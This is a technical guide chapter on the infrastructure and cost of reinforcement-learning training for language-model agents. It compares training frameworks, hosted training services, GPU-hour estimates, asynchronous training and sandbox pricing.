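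## Choosing a training framework or a hosted service

A group with tasks and a grader still needs software to run the training loop. It can install a free framework on GPUs it owns or rents, or pay a company that runs the GPUs and charges by the token.

### What the software has to do

A framework connects a generator to a trainer. The generator usually runs on vLLM or SGLang, two programs for serving language models quickly. The trainer runs on software that splits a model across many GPUs, such as PyTorch's FSDP, Nvidia's Megatron or Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of its framework prime-rl describes a third program, the orchestrator, which coordinates the two and needs only CPUs. It starts the rollouts, computes the advantages, packs finished rollouts into batches and passes new weights to the generator.

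The open-source framework OpenRLHF offers three ways to pass new weights from the trainer to the generator. In the first, the generator and trainer take turns on the same GPUs, so every rollout uses the latest weights. In the second, they work at the same time on separate GPUs. The third works like the second but also lets the generator load new weights in the middle of a rollout, which may then contain tokens from two versions of the model. OpenRLHF's developers recommend the first for testing a recipe and the other two, which are faster, once the recipe works.

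The framework also has to work with an outside harness. Many harnesses send requests to a model in OpenAI's API format. OpenRLHF can run a local server that accepts this format and records the tokens, so a group can train with the same harness it will use afterwards. This feature is worth having because changing only the harness moved Qwen3.5-9B's score by 20 points in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

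The record must contain the exact tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the software that splits text might turn the saved word into one. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never chose. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by saving the input tokens, output tokens and probabilities of each model call. Saving calls separately also helps when the harness shortens or summarises the history, since the rollout is then no longer one continuous text.

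Finally, the framework has to handle failures. SkyRL-Agent ends a rollout that runs out of context, but after a malformed command it returns an explanation of the error and lets the model try again. Failures outside the agent can do more damage. When Cao and colleagues trained a search agent, the separate model that summarised web pages became overloaded and caused timeouts around the 30th update. The reward dropped and took several updates to recover.

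### Comparing the frameworks

OpenRLHF appeared in August 2023, when reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant scoring single answers. According to Chen and colleagues, it strongly influenced later frameworks, and several of its maintainers went on to develop verl and slime. Zilin Zhu, for example, co-wrote both OpenRLHF and slime. verl came from ByteDance's Seed team. slime was used to train the GLM models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2. SkyRL, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the software company Anyscale, reuses code from both verl and OpenRLHF.

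| Framework | Trainer; generator | Asynchronous and multi-turn training | Largest example | Small example | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | FSDP or Megatron; vLLM, SGLang or Transformers | Multi-turn; asynchronous modes labelled experimental | DeepSeek, 671B | 4 AMD GPUs | verl-project, begun at ByteDance |
| OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed; vLLM | Both | 70B or more | 8B model on 8 GPUs | Volunteers |
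| SkyRL | FSDP or Megatron; vLLM, SGLang or a compatible server | Both | 397B | 8 H100s | Berkeley and Anyscale |
| slime | Megatron; SGLang | Both, with a coding-agent example | GLM-5.2, 744B, on 256 H100s | 4B model on 8 H100s | THUDM, a Tsinghua University group |
| prime-rl | FSDP; vLLM | Both, asynchronous by default | GLM-5 on 256 H200s, by Chen and colleagues | 4B adapter on one H100 | Prime Intellect, which rents out GPUs |

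Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* includes a small text-reversal example that runs in a few minutes on one consumer graphics card. The example is enough to check an installation but not to train a useful agent.

The large examples don't all involve agents either. slime's *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100* trains the model on mathematics problems. A model this large also needs a lot of setup. Converting the weights to the training format takes 32 GPUs, and dividing the model's 78 layers evenly among eight groups of GPUs causes an error because each group has to start on a particular kind of layer. The published recipe includes a working division, but an outside group with a different model or cluster might have to find its own.

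The group may be able to use a smaller cluster if it accepts slower training. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* gives a minimum of 96 H20s (a less powerful Nvidia chip) for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 for Qwen3-235B. These setups keep part of the training data in ordinary memory, and each machine needs 1.6 terabytes of that memory.

Hugging Face maintains another framework, TRL, which extends the Transformers library that many fine-tuning projects use. TRL can generate rollouts with vLLM, and the watercolour project described earlier used it with an OpenEnv environment. A group that already knows Transformers and wants to train a small model can reasonably start with TRL. The other five frameworks are designed more for large clusters.

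For models up to about 32 billion parameters, a working example close to the planned job is probably more useful than support for trillion-parameter models. For terminal tasks, a group might start with SkyRL, which both OpenThoughts-Agent and Endless Terminals used. For a large GLM model, slime already has tested settings.

### What it was like to use prime-rl and slime

Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tried both frameworks on large models. They liked prime-rl's simple configuration files, its separate orchestrator and the instructions it includes for AI coding assistants. But they lost a lot of time because its installation tool, uv, kept removing a component they had compiled by hand. Prime Intellect warns in its instructions that ordinary uv commands will do this, but Chen and colleagues still asked for more explanation of how uv works.

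Prime Intellect's sandbox service, which was still in beta, caused many of their failed runs. The error messages were hard to interpret and usually came late in a run. A check before the run could have caught some of the causes, such as running out of credit or leaving old sandboxes open.

They found slime's code clean and easy to extend with their own functions for rollouts, rewards and logging. Its documentation had little on asynchronous training, so they worked out the differences between its modes mostly by trial and error.

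A less well-connected group might have more trouble than Chen and colleagues, who got hardware and tested recipes from Prime Intellect and advice on settings from slime's main developer. Their account is from June 2026 and may be out of date, because both frameworks change quickly.

### How much better software saved

The SkyRL-Agent model took 4,601 H100-hours to train, compared with 9,180 for DeepSWE, which had the same starting model and tasks. That is a saving of just under half, though Cao and colleagues report that SkyRL-Agent cut the cost of training by more than half. With the same simple harness, DeepSWE solved 36.4% of SWE-bench Verified, three percentage points less than the SkyRL-Agent model. DeepSWE's developers reported a higher score using a different harness.

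Part of the saving came from better scheduling. SkyRL-Agent splits each rollout into starting the sandbox, running the agent and grading the result. While some rollouts are starting or being graded on CPUs, others use the GPUs. This kept the GPUs about 90% busy during generation, which ran 1.55 times as fast as it did with a simpler scheduler in the same framework.

The rest came from the training recipe. With only a command line, the agent failed to solve about 50 of 64 tasks, and as a result many groups of rollouts gave no training signal. Cao and colleagues added a tool that searches code by its structure and hints for when the agent got stuck. The trained model reached its SWE-bench score without the search tool.

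The published figures don't show how much each change saved, because Cao and colleagues changed the tools at the same time as the scheduler, and they compared their scheduler with another of their own, not with DeepSWE's. A group that installs SkyRL but gives its agent poor tools can't count on halving its bill.

Framework updates can also reduce costs. SkyRL (2026) describes a new way to distribute rollouts among copies of the model that raised generation speed by up to 1.4 times on a task of more than 40 turns. Packing training batches by token count instead of by number of rollouts often at least doubled training speed. These are the developers' own measurements, and the gain depends on the task and the cluster.

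### Standard formats for environments

The same environment can work with several frameworks. Most environments have one function that resets them and another that takes an action and returns the result. If task sets and frameworks share an agreed format, connecting ten task sets to five frameworks takes 15 connections, one for each task set and framework, instead of as many as 50 separate adapters.

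Several such formats exist:

- OpenEnv runs an environment as a small server, usually in a container. The training program sends actions to it and gets results and rewards back.
- Prime Intellect's verifiers library packages the tasks, the interaction with the model and the reward functions together. Developers share these packages on its Environments Hub.
- Harbor, from the developers of Terminal-Bench, stores each task as a folder with an instruction, a recipe for the container and tests. It suits agents that work in a terminal.

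SkyRL can use all three. The main benefit of a shared format is that a team can change frameworks without rewriting its tasks. *PRIME-RL* describes the same aim of keeping environment development separate from the training system. A shared format also makes it easier to use the same environment for testing and training.

Cao and colleagues tried a similar separation on the training side by connecting SkyRL-Agent to three systems. They used SkyRL to train a search agent, verl to train a desktop agent, and the hosted service Tinker to train an agent that manages its own memory. These runs show that the connections work, but not that the results would be the same, because they never trained the same agent on all three systems.

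A team that moves a task set to a new framework should measure the starting model's success rate again, because two harnesses can differ even when they use a common format. A common format also doesn't fix a weak grader or an outdated container.

### Training an adapter

Most of the runs in earlier sections could change every parameter in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

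W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices, and training changes only those. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. Cao and colleagues used a rank of 128 for their memory agent, which would make B 4,096 by 128 and A 128 by 4,096. Together these have 1.05 million numbers, or 6% of the original.

Training an adapter and leaving the model's own weights unchanged saves memory, because the trainer usually stores several extra numbers for every parameter it changes. In a common setup, full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 gigabytes for a 27-billion-parameter model, not counting memory for rollouts. The unchanged weights of the same model take only 54 gigabytes. Mind Lab used the verl framework to train an adapter for a trillion-parameter model on 64 Nvidia H800s.

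An adapter can't represent every change that full training could make. This limit may matter little in reinforcement learning, where each long rollout provides only one score to learn from. But Cao and colleagues didn't also train their memory agent with full training for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether an adapter matches full training on long tasks.

### Paying for a hosted service

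Adapters also let one set of GPUs serve many customers, who can all share the original model. Thinking Machines sells adapter training through its service Tinker. The customer's program requests the model's next action from Tinker, runs it in a sandbox and sends back the result. After grading the rollouts, the program sends them with their advantages to Tinker, which updates the adapter. Tinker allocates the GPUs and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), recovers from errors automatically.

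In October 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed separate prices for new input, repeated input, output and training. The last two columns of the table apply these prices to a 50-turn rollout. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300, and the model rereads the whole history before each action. The calculation assumes that Tinker charges the lower price for all repeated input.

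| Model (parameters used per token) | Repeated input, per million tokens | New input | Output | Training | One rollout | 6,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (all) | $0.06 | $0.30 | $0.81 | $1.46 | $0.17 | $1,080 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (3B) | $0.09 | $0.45 | $1.34 | $1.18 | $0.20 | $1,310 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (all) | $0.14 | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 | $0.48 | $3,100 |
| GLM-5.3, 753B (40B) | $0.76 | $3.78 | $12.15 | $14.58 | $1.97 | $12,600 |
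| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 2.8T (104B) | $1.20 | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $3.66 | $23,400 |

On a hosted service, 100 updates of 64 rollouts each would cost about $23,400, even for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Without the service, a group would need a large cluster and people who know how to run it.

Rereading the history is the largest expense for three of the five models, and the second largest, after training, for Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rereading accounts for 11 of the 20 cents that a 50-turn rollout costs, and paying the full input price for it would more than triple the bill. Rereading also makes longer rollouts disproportionately expensive. A 100-turn rollout would cost about 73 cents, 3.6 times as much as a 50-turn one, partly because it needs the longer-context version of the model, which costs more to train.

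These prices cover only the model. The customer must also supply the tasks, harness, sandboxes and grader, write the training program and choose its settings. The customer also pays for rollouts that don't improve the model and for runs that fail because of the customer's own mistakes.

A group training a small model may spend less by renting GPUs and running the training itself. Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that the hosted service Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs for small models, but considers it good value for occasional experiments and for large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Huynh's company, Beam, sells GPU computing, so it benefits if customers rent.

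SkyRL-Agent's run provides a rough check. It used 64,000 rollouts over 125 updates, which works out to 14 cents per rollout at $2 per H100-hour, the rate Shen and colleagues used in their estimate. Under the table's assumptions, a 25-turn rollout with Qwen3.8-27B on Tinker would cost about 20 cents. That is about 40% more, even though the model is slightly smaller and Tinker trains only an adapter, but experts ran SkyRL-Agent's training efficiently.

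Chen and colleagues found Tinker more cost-efficient for large models than running the training themselves. One likely reason is that a hosted service can give idle GPUs to other customers. In their GLM-5 run, the training GPUs were idle most of the time.

### Depending on the provider

Because Thinking Machines runs the hardware, it decides which models to offer, what to charge and whom to accept as a customer. In June 2026 it retired 19 models, including Qwen3-32B, the starting model for SkyRL-Agent, DeepSWE and the best SERA model, so a group that wanted to repeat those runs would have to do so elsewhere. In July it raised the price of training Qwen3-8B by 10%.

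Sacra's *Thinking Machines* reports that Tinker customers can download what they have trained. According to SkyRL's *Releases*, a program written for Tinker can also run unchanged on a customer's own GPUs through SkyRL, and verl has released a similar tool. If Tinker refused to serve a group, that would therefore do little to stop the group from training a 9B model, which needs only a few rented GPUs. It would be a bigger obstacle for a group that wanted to train GLM-5.3 and couldn't run a large enough cluster itself.

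## Estimating GPU time for rollouts and weight updates

A group that trains on its own or rented GPUs can estimate the cost from the number and length of its rollouts and the speed of the GPUs. The hardest part to predict is how much of the GPU time will go into rollouts that change the model.

### The calculation

The estimate has four parts:

1. Count the rollouts. A step here means one pass through the training cycle, from drawing the tasks to updating the weights.

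   rollouts = steps × tasks per step × rollouts per task

2. Work out the generation time.

   generation GPU-hours = rollouts × tokens written per rollout / (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

The rollout length and generation speed should come from a short trial with the planned harness. The trial should run as many rollouts per GPU as the real run will, because a GPU generates far more tokens per second when many rollouts share it.

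3. Add the training time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter that the model uses on that token.

   training GPU-hours = 6 × parameters used per token × total tokens / (operations per second per GPU × 3,600)

Estimating GPU time requires the speed the trainer actually reaches, which can be far below the chip's maximum. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the trainer reached 10.5% of that maximum.

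4. Divide the sum by the share of useful work, meaning the share of the GPU time that goes into rollouts the trainer learns from. Idle GPUs, discarded rollouts and groups in which every attempt gets the same reward all reduce this share.

The useful share is hard to guess, so a second estimate helps. If the generator and trainer take turns, a step lasts at least as long as its slowest rollout, however many GPUs the group rents. The second estimate is therefore the number of GPUs times the number of steps times the length of a step's slowest rollout. A cautious group budgets for the larger of the two estimates.

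### A 35-billion-parameter example

The official coding example for slime trains Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. According to *slime coding_agent_rl*, its script runs 100 steps with 8 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task:

100 × 8 × 8 = 6,400 rollouts

Each rollout can last up to 30 minutes and fill a context of 96,000 tokens. The script uses 64 H100s, which generate a batch of rollouts together and then switch to updating the weights.

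The notes estimate that the run would take 33 to 50 hours, or 20 to 30 minutes per step. This is a guess based on the 30-minute limit, because their author tested the agent's software on ordinary processors but never ran the training. It comes to

64 × 33 = 2,112 H100-hours, or 64 × 50 = 3,200 H100-hours,

which is 20 to 30 minutes of GPU time per rollout.

An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the run would cost $6,230 to $9,440, or $0.97 to $1.48 per rollout.

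For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per H100-hour for actual rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. With those prices and the two running times, the cost could be between $5,790 and $11,300.

Long contracts can be cheaper per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. But renting 64 H100s for a year at that price would cost $1.3 million, so a one-year contract doesn't suit a two-day run. Short-term rentals had sold out at the time, so a group may not always find GPUs at the listed price.

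The number of rollouts, the number of GPUs and the time limits come from the script. The hours are the least certain part of the estimate and could be too low. If one rollout in every step used its full 30 minutes plus the full ten minutes allowed for grading, the 100 steps would take 67 hours and cost about $12,600, not counting weight updates.

### One rollout per GPU

The calculation based on tokens gives a much lower estimate. Suppose the model writes 20,000 tokens per rollout and a fully loaded H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second. Generating 6,400 rollouts would then take 36 H100-hours. If every rollout filled the 96,000-token context and the trainer reached 10.5% of the chip's maximum speed, the weight updates would take another 30. The total is 66 H100-hours, or 2% to 3% of the notes' estimate of 2,112 to 3,200.

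Both token-based figures are rough because the generation speed is an assumption and the rule for training leaves out the extra work that long contexts require and the time spent moving data. But even if the true total were five times as high, most of the GPU time in the slime example would still be wasted.

Spreading 64 rollouts over 64 GPUs gives each GPU only one. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, but one read can serve dozens of rollouts, so running one rollout takes almost as much work as running many. A GPU with only one rollout also sits idle whenever the agent is waiting for a test to finish.

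Cao and colleagues loaded their GPUs much more heavily, running batches of 512 rollouts on 16 H100s, or 32 per GPU. Their SkyRL-Agent run used 4,601 H100-hours for 64,000 rollouts, or 4.3 H100-minutes per rollout, including weight updates. At that rate, slime's 6,400 rollouts would take 460 H100-hours and cost about $1,360.

The two runs aren't directly comparable because SkyRL-Agent's 32B model uses about ten times as many parameters per token as slime's, but its context limit was only a third as long. Still, the $1,360 figure comes from a completed run, so the higher estimate looks more like the price of finishing in two days than the minimum cost. With the same number of GPU-hours, SkyRL-Agent's run would take 12 days on 16 H100s.

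The slime notes also suggest a smaller version for one machine with 8 H100s. It uses 4 tasks per step, 4 rollouts per task and a context of about 32,000 tokens. If its steps also took 20 to 30 minutes, 100 of them would cost $780 to $1,180, though steps are likely to be slower, according to the notes. The model would have only 1,600 rollouts to learn from. Smaller groups of rollouts are also more likely to give no training signal. On a task that the model solves 10% of the time, this happens with 66% of groups of four, compared with 43% of groups of eight.

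### Why long rollouts cost so much

A longer rollout contains more tokens and uses more memory while it runs. The generator keeps a key-value cache, which stores what the model has calculated about each earlier token so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. The cache grows with every command and result. When it is full, the generator can't start another rollout.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes two runs on simulated consulting, banking and legal work. One used the same 35B model as the slime example, and the other used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Mercor sells the tasks it trained on, though this gives it little reason to misreport its GPU settings. It calculates two limits on the number of rollouts in progress at once and uses the lower one:

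cache limit = tokens that fit in the cache / average tokens per rollout

staleness limit = (allowed staleness + 1) × tasks per step × rollouts per task

Mercor accepted rollouts up to three updates old and used 16 tasks per step with 16 rollouts each, so its staleness limit was

(3 + 1) × 16 × 16 = 1,024.

The trainer uses 256 rollouts per update. If 1,024 are in progress, the last of them go into the fourth batch, after three updates have changed the model. Any additional rollouts would be too old by the time the trainer used them.

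In both runs, the cache reached its limit before other resources did. Mercor ran 550 rollouts at once on 4 generation machines with the 35B model, and 300 on 12 machines with the 397B model. The number of rollouts per machine therefore fell from about 138 to 25, probably mainly because the larger model's weights left less room for the cache.

The table shows what happens as rollouts get longer. It assumes that 550 rollouts averaging 60,000 tokens fill the cache, giving it a capacity of 33 million tokens, and that a rollout of this length takes 20 minutes. Mercor's rollouts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

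| Average length | Cache limit | Staleness limit | Rollouts at once | Time per rollout | Time for 6,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 tokens | 2,200 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5 minutes | 0.5 hours |
| 30,000 tokens | 1,100 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 minutes | 1.0 hours |
| 60,000 tokens | 550 | 1,024 | 550 | 20 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 120,000 tokens | 275 | 1,024 | 275 | 40 minutes | 15.5 hours |

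While the KV cache has room, doubling the rollout length doubles the generation time. Once the cache is full, doubling the length roughly quadruples the time, because half as many rollouts can run at once and each one takes twice as long.

The remaining rollouts don't run much faster to compensate. For each new token, the GPU has to read the weights and the rollout histories in the cache. Reading a full cache takes about the same time whether it holds 550 short histories or 275 long ones, but the GPU produces only half as many tokens with the long ones.

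Longer tasks can also lower the success rate, so more rollout groups give no training signal. A team that moves from 50-action to 100-action tasks should therefore run a new trial instead of doubling its old budget.

### Running the generator and trainer together

In synchronous training, the generator and trainer take turns, as in the slime example. Towards the end of each batch, most of the GPUs are idle while a few slow rollouts, called stragglers, finish.

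Stragglers can slow nearly every training step. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, 3% to 8% of rollouts reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. If 5% of rollouts do this at random, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one, and so do 96% of batches of 64. Nearly every step then has to wait for a rollout of maximum length.

In asynchronous training, the generator starts new rollouts while the trainer works on finished ones. Finished rollouts go into a queue, and the trainer takes a batch when enough are ready. If the generator is too slow, the queue empties and the trainer has to wait. If it is too fast, rollouts get stale in the queue. Bai and colleagues discard rollouts that are more than a set number of updates old.

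With in-flight weight updates, the generator pauses its unfinished rollouts, loads the new weights and resumes. It records the probability it gave each token, which lets the trainer correct for some of the difference between the old and new versions of the model. Mercor used these recorded probabilities directly in its updates, so the trainer didn't need an extra pass over each rollout, which matters when a rollout has 100,000 tokens.

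GRPO still has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, and Bai and colleagues point out that rollouts that finish early get staler in the meantime. Other researchers proposed a method that avoids the wait by using a critic to learn from one rollout at a time. Bai and colleagues' version of this method still uses groups until its critic becomes accurate enough.

Asynchronous training can also make early results confusing, and a team that doesn't expect this might stop a run that is working. The average score fell at the start of both of Mercor's runs. Mercor attributes this to easy tasks finishing sooner and filling the first batches, while harder ones arrive later.

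Another way to deal with stragglers is to save them and finish them later, a technique called partial rollouts. Chen and colleagues tried slime's version, which interrupts unfinished rollouts when a batch is full or new weights are ready. The generator clears their cache, so it must process each rollout's whole history again before continuing.

The sandbox has to stay open in the meantime because it may contain half-finished edits. Chen and colleagues couldn't restore a sandbox that failed during the pause, so they counted those rollouts as failures. The updated model also has to continue from an older version's changes, which it might not have made itself. If it then fails, the update penalises it partly for the older version's choices. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in their run, but they didn't test it separately.

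### Four measured runs

Chen and colleagues ran four experiments on software tasks with large models, and all four experiments were asynchronous to some degree. Three used the same Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token.

| Model | GPU type | Generator GPUs | Trainer GPUs | Context limit | Trainer time spent waiting | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
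| Qwen3-235B Thinking, with prime-rl | H200 | 192 | 64 | 32,000 | 30% | 60% of rollouts discarded |
| GLM-5, with prime-rl | H200 | 128 | 128 | 64,000 | 74% | 55% of tasks too easy |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, with verl | GB300 | 24 | 32, later 48 | 128,000 | 30–60% | 3–8% of rollouts reached the limit |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, with slime | H200 | 64 | 32 | 32,000 | 60% | Many rollouts paused and resumed |

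In every run, the generator was too slow to keep up with the trainer. In the first run, the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts a second, but the generator delivered only 1.95, even though it had three times as many GPUs. To avoid waiting for slow rollouts, the system started more than it needed and threw away the unfinished ones once a batch was full. It discarded 60% of the rollouts it started.

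Despite this waste, the first run used little GPU time per rollout. Dividing its 256 GPUs by 1.95 rollouts a second gives 131 GPU-seconds, or 2.2 GPU-minutes, for each rollout the trainer received. An H200 cost $6.88 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes, so each rollout would cost about 25 cents. SkyRL-Agent's rollouts would cost 21 cents at that week's H100 price. Both are well below the $0.97 to $1.48 estimated for the slime example, which uses far fewer parameters per token but allows contexts three times as long.

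These estimates are per rollout and don't include how many rollouts it takes to improve the model. In the first run, the tasks were slightly too hard, and the number of rollout groups without a single success jumped after the first update. The average reward was recovering only slowly.

The GLM-5 run had the opposite problem, with tasks that were too easy. Its trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered useful ones. With 128 training GPUs waiting 74% of the time, the idle time would cost about $650 an hour at the late-November price.

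Moving GPUs from the trainer to the generator would have helped the GLM-5 run much more than the first run. If each side's speed is proportional to its number of GPUs, the best split for the first run would be about 207 for the generator and 49 for the trainer, which would deliver only 8% more rollouts. For the GLM-5 run, it would be about 213 and 43, which would deliver two-thirds more. But 43 GPUs might not have enough memory to train a model as large as GLM-5 on long rollouts.

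Replacing the easy tasks could have saved more. If the model learned nothing from 55% of the groups, replacing them all with useful groups would have produced up to 2.2 times as many useful rollouts from the same number of attempts. The real gain would probably be smaller, since harder tasks tend to take longer.

### Ways to cut the bill

Choosing tasks of the right difficulty is a good place to start because it needs no change to the training software, but the selection may go out of date as the model improves.

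A group can also rent fewer GPUs and run more rollouts on each. This could help a lot in a case like the slime example, where each GPU runs only one rollout. The run takes more days, though, and beyond some point the cache fills up and rollouts have to wait for space. When Mercor split its GPUs between the generator and the trainer for asynchronous training, it gave the generator as few as it could without making the trainer wait.

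Allowing more staleness reduces waiting but can make training unstable. Mercor allowed 3 updates, while Chen and colleagues allowed 16 in their two prime-rl runs. For the batches of 512 rollouts in those two runs, Mercor's formula gives a limit of 8,704 rollouts, so the staleness limit was unlikely to restrict them. Neither team published a comparison of different staleness limits, and a small group would be safer starting near 3 updates.

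Discarding stragglers saves the trainer time but wastes the work done on them. It also removes the longest rollouts most often, so the model may get less practice on the tasks that need the most actions. Stopping rollouts early when they look hopeless has a similar risk, because some slow attempts would have succeeded. Partial rollouts keep the work already done but need sandboxes that can stay open between batches.

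Shorter rollouts save tokens and cache space. Limiting the length of each tool result prevents one large file from filling the context, though it may hide something the agent needs. Mercor also had the harness prompt the model to finish when only 20% of its context was left, so that fewer rollouts ended without an answer. It reports that this raised the 35B model's test score by 3.0 points, even when the tests didn't include the reminder.

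Other ways of handling length worked less well. Excluding overlong rollouts from the update lowered the score by 1.5 points, and penalizing length did not help at any setting Mercor tried.

Changing how the trainer averages its updates might also improve results from the same rollouts. If every token counts equally, tasks with long rollouts have much more influence than tasks with short ones. Mercor gave each task equal weight instead and reports a gain of 3.9 points. However, it cites the same two runs for both this gain and the 3.0-point gain from the reminder, so the separate effects are uncertain.

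Finally, a group can speed up generation itself. In three of their four runs, Chen and colleagues stored the generator's weights at lower precision than the trainer's, which saves memory and makes the calculations faster. They also moved part of the GLM-5 cache to ordinary memory and used separate GPUs for reading the history and writing new tokens.

These changes can make the generator and trainer assign different probabilities to the same token, which makes the updates less accurate. Mercor found such an error when it combined a cache in ordinary memory with in-flight weight updates on its type of model. It caught this by comparing the two log probabilities over a few training steps, and considers an average difference below 0.03 healthy. A group can repeat this short check whenever it changes how the generator runs.

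## Running thousands of sandboxes

A run like Mercor's, with 550 rollouts in progress at once, needs at least 550 sandboxes. They usually cost less than the GPUs, but the GPUs sit idle if the sandboxes fail.

### What a sandbox has to do

Before a sandbox can start, the server has to download the container image, unless it already has a copy. The sandbox then has to preserve edited files and installed packages, and keep background programs running, between the agent's commands. If the tests run in a second, clean sandbox, the system has to start that one too. Afterwards it has to delete every sandbox, even if the program that requested them has crashed.

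Sandboxes spend most of a rollout waiting for the model's next action. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's sandbox service for agent training, reports that they were idle 74–91% of the time in the sampled runs. One server can therefore hold many sandboxes, as long as they aren't all busy at the same time.

### Containers, virtual machines and hosted services

Containers on one server share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates it better but uses more memory. Kubernetes is software that spreads containers over many servers. A hosted service runs containers or small virtual machines for its customers and charges by the second.

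The prices below are for a sandbox that can use up to four virtual processors (vCPUs) and 16 GB of memory. All except the virtual machine's price come from *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared providers in September 2026. The virtual machine's price is an eighth of what the paper's rented server costs.

| Option | Typical start | Isolation | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
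| Containers on the GPU server | Seconds, if the image is there | Shared kernel | Almost nothing extra |
| Kubernetes on rented servers | About 2 seconds alone, minutes in a large burst | Shared kernel | 10 cents |
| Hosted sandbox | Often under a second | Depends on the company | 20 to 84 cents |
| One cloud virtual machine each | Slowest | Own kernel | 38 cents |

Kubernetes costs so little here because 252 sandboxes share 256 vCPUs. Each sandbox can briefly use four, but they can't all do so at once. The price also excludes the cost of the engineer who keeps the system running.

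When sandboxes share a server's kernel, one agent can crash them all. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when an agent searching all the files on its system read a special file and triggered a bug. The program gVisor handles many of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the kernel, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a growing number of complex tasks that had compatibility problems with it. Plain containers are probably good enough for ordinary repositories, but a group shouldn't keep passwords or its only copy of the model on the same server.

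### How much speed matters

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct comparison of speed. The tests ran the same fixed commands in single containers, hosted sandboxes, Kubernetes containers and cloud virtual machines, with 100 trials of each workload. Hosted sandboxes started fastest, but all five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

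On the lightest workload, a minimal command, start times differed by up to 110-fold, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the virtual machine slowest. The gap between those two shrank to about 1.9-fold on the heaviest workload (cloning a repository, applying a patch and running tests), because this work takes a while on any system.

The team also timed rollouts of 150 actions, leaving out the model's generation time and the grading. The fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5 seconds. The table converts this into machine-hours:

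| Rollouts | Fastest option | Slowest option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 42 hours | 76 hours | 34 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 6,500 hours | 11,800 hours | 5,300 hours |

At 33 cents per sandbox-hour, the difference would cost about $11 for 6,400 rollouts and $1,760 for a million. Idle GPUs could cost more. If each of the 100 steps in the slime example took 19 seconds longer, its 64 H100s would be idle for a total of 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100. That is under 2% of the estimated GPU bill, so a small group can choose sandboxes on price and reliability rather than speed.

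Yan and colleagues kept sandboxes ready in advance, which cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but raised reserved processor time to about 2.5 times its previous level. They found no clear lasting gain in training speed across three pairs of runs.

Strongly isolated sandboxes can also start quickly. In the same team's tests, a system that restores saved virtual machines had a small one ready in 0.08 seconds. The Daytona team deliberately left out such optimisations.

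### The bill for 6,400 rollouts

E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* gives a price of $0.000014 per vCPU per second and $0.0000045 per GiB of memory per second. The example in *slime coding_agent_rl* uses 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB, which cost

4 × $0.000014 + 8 × $0.0000045 = $0.000092 per second, or 33 cents an hour.

The total depends on how long the agent and the tests take:

| Sandbox time per rollout, including grading | Cost per rollout | Cost of 6,400 rollouts |
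|---|---|---|
| 520 seconds | 5 cents | $306 |
| 1,140 seconds | 10 cents | $671 |
| 2,400 seconds, the maximum | 22 cents | $1,413 |

The GPUs for this run would cost an estimated $6,230 to $9,440, so sandboxes are a fairly small part of the budget. But if the group used its GPUs as efficiently as SkyRL-Agent did, they would cost only about $1,360, and the sandboxes could cost as much.

The cost also depends on the host's billing rules. E2B charges for all the capacity a customer allocates, even while the sandbox waits for the model, but doesn't charge for paused sandboxes. Modal, another hosting company, charges for the capacity requested or the capacity used, whichever is larger, according to its *Sandbox resources and pricing*. At Modal's listed prices, the middle case in the table would cost about $965 if the group reserved the full 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB, or about $190 if it reserved very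 little and billed use averaged one vCPU and 1 GiB.

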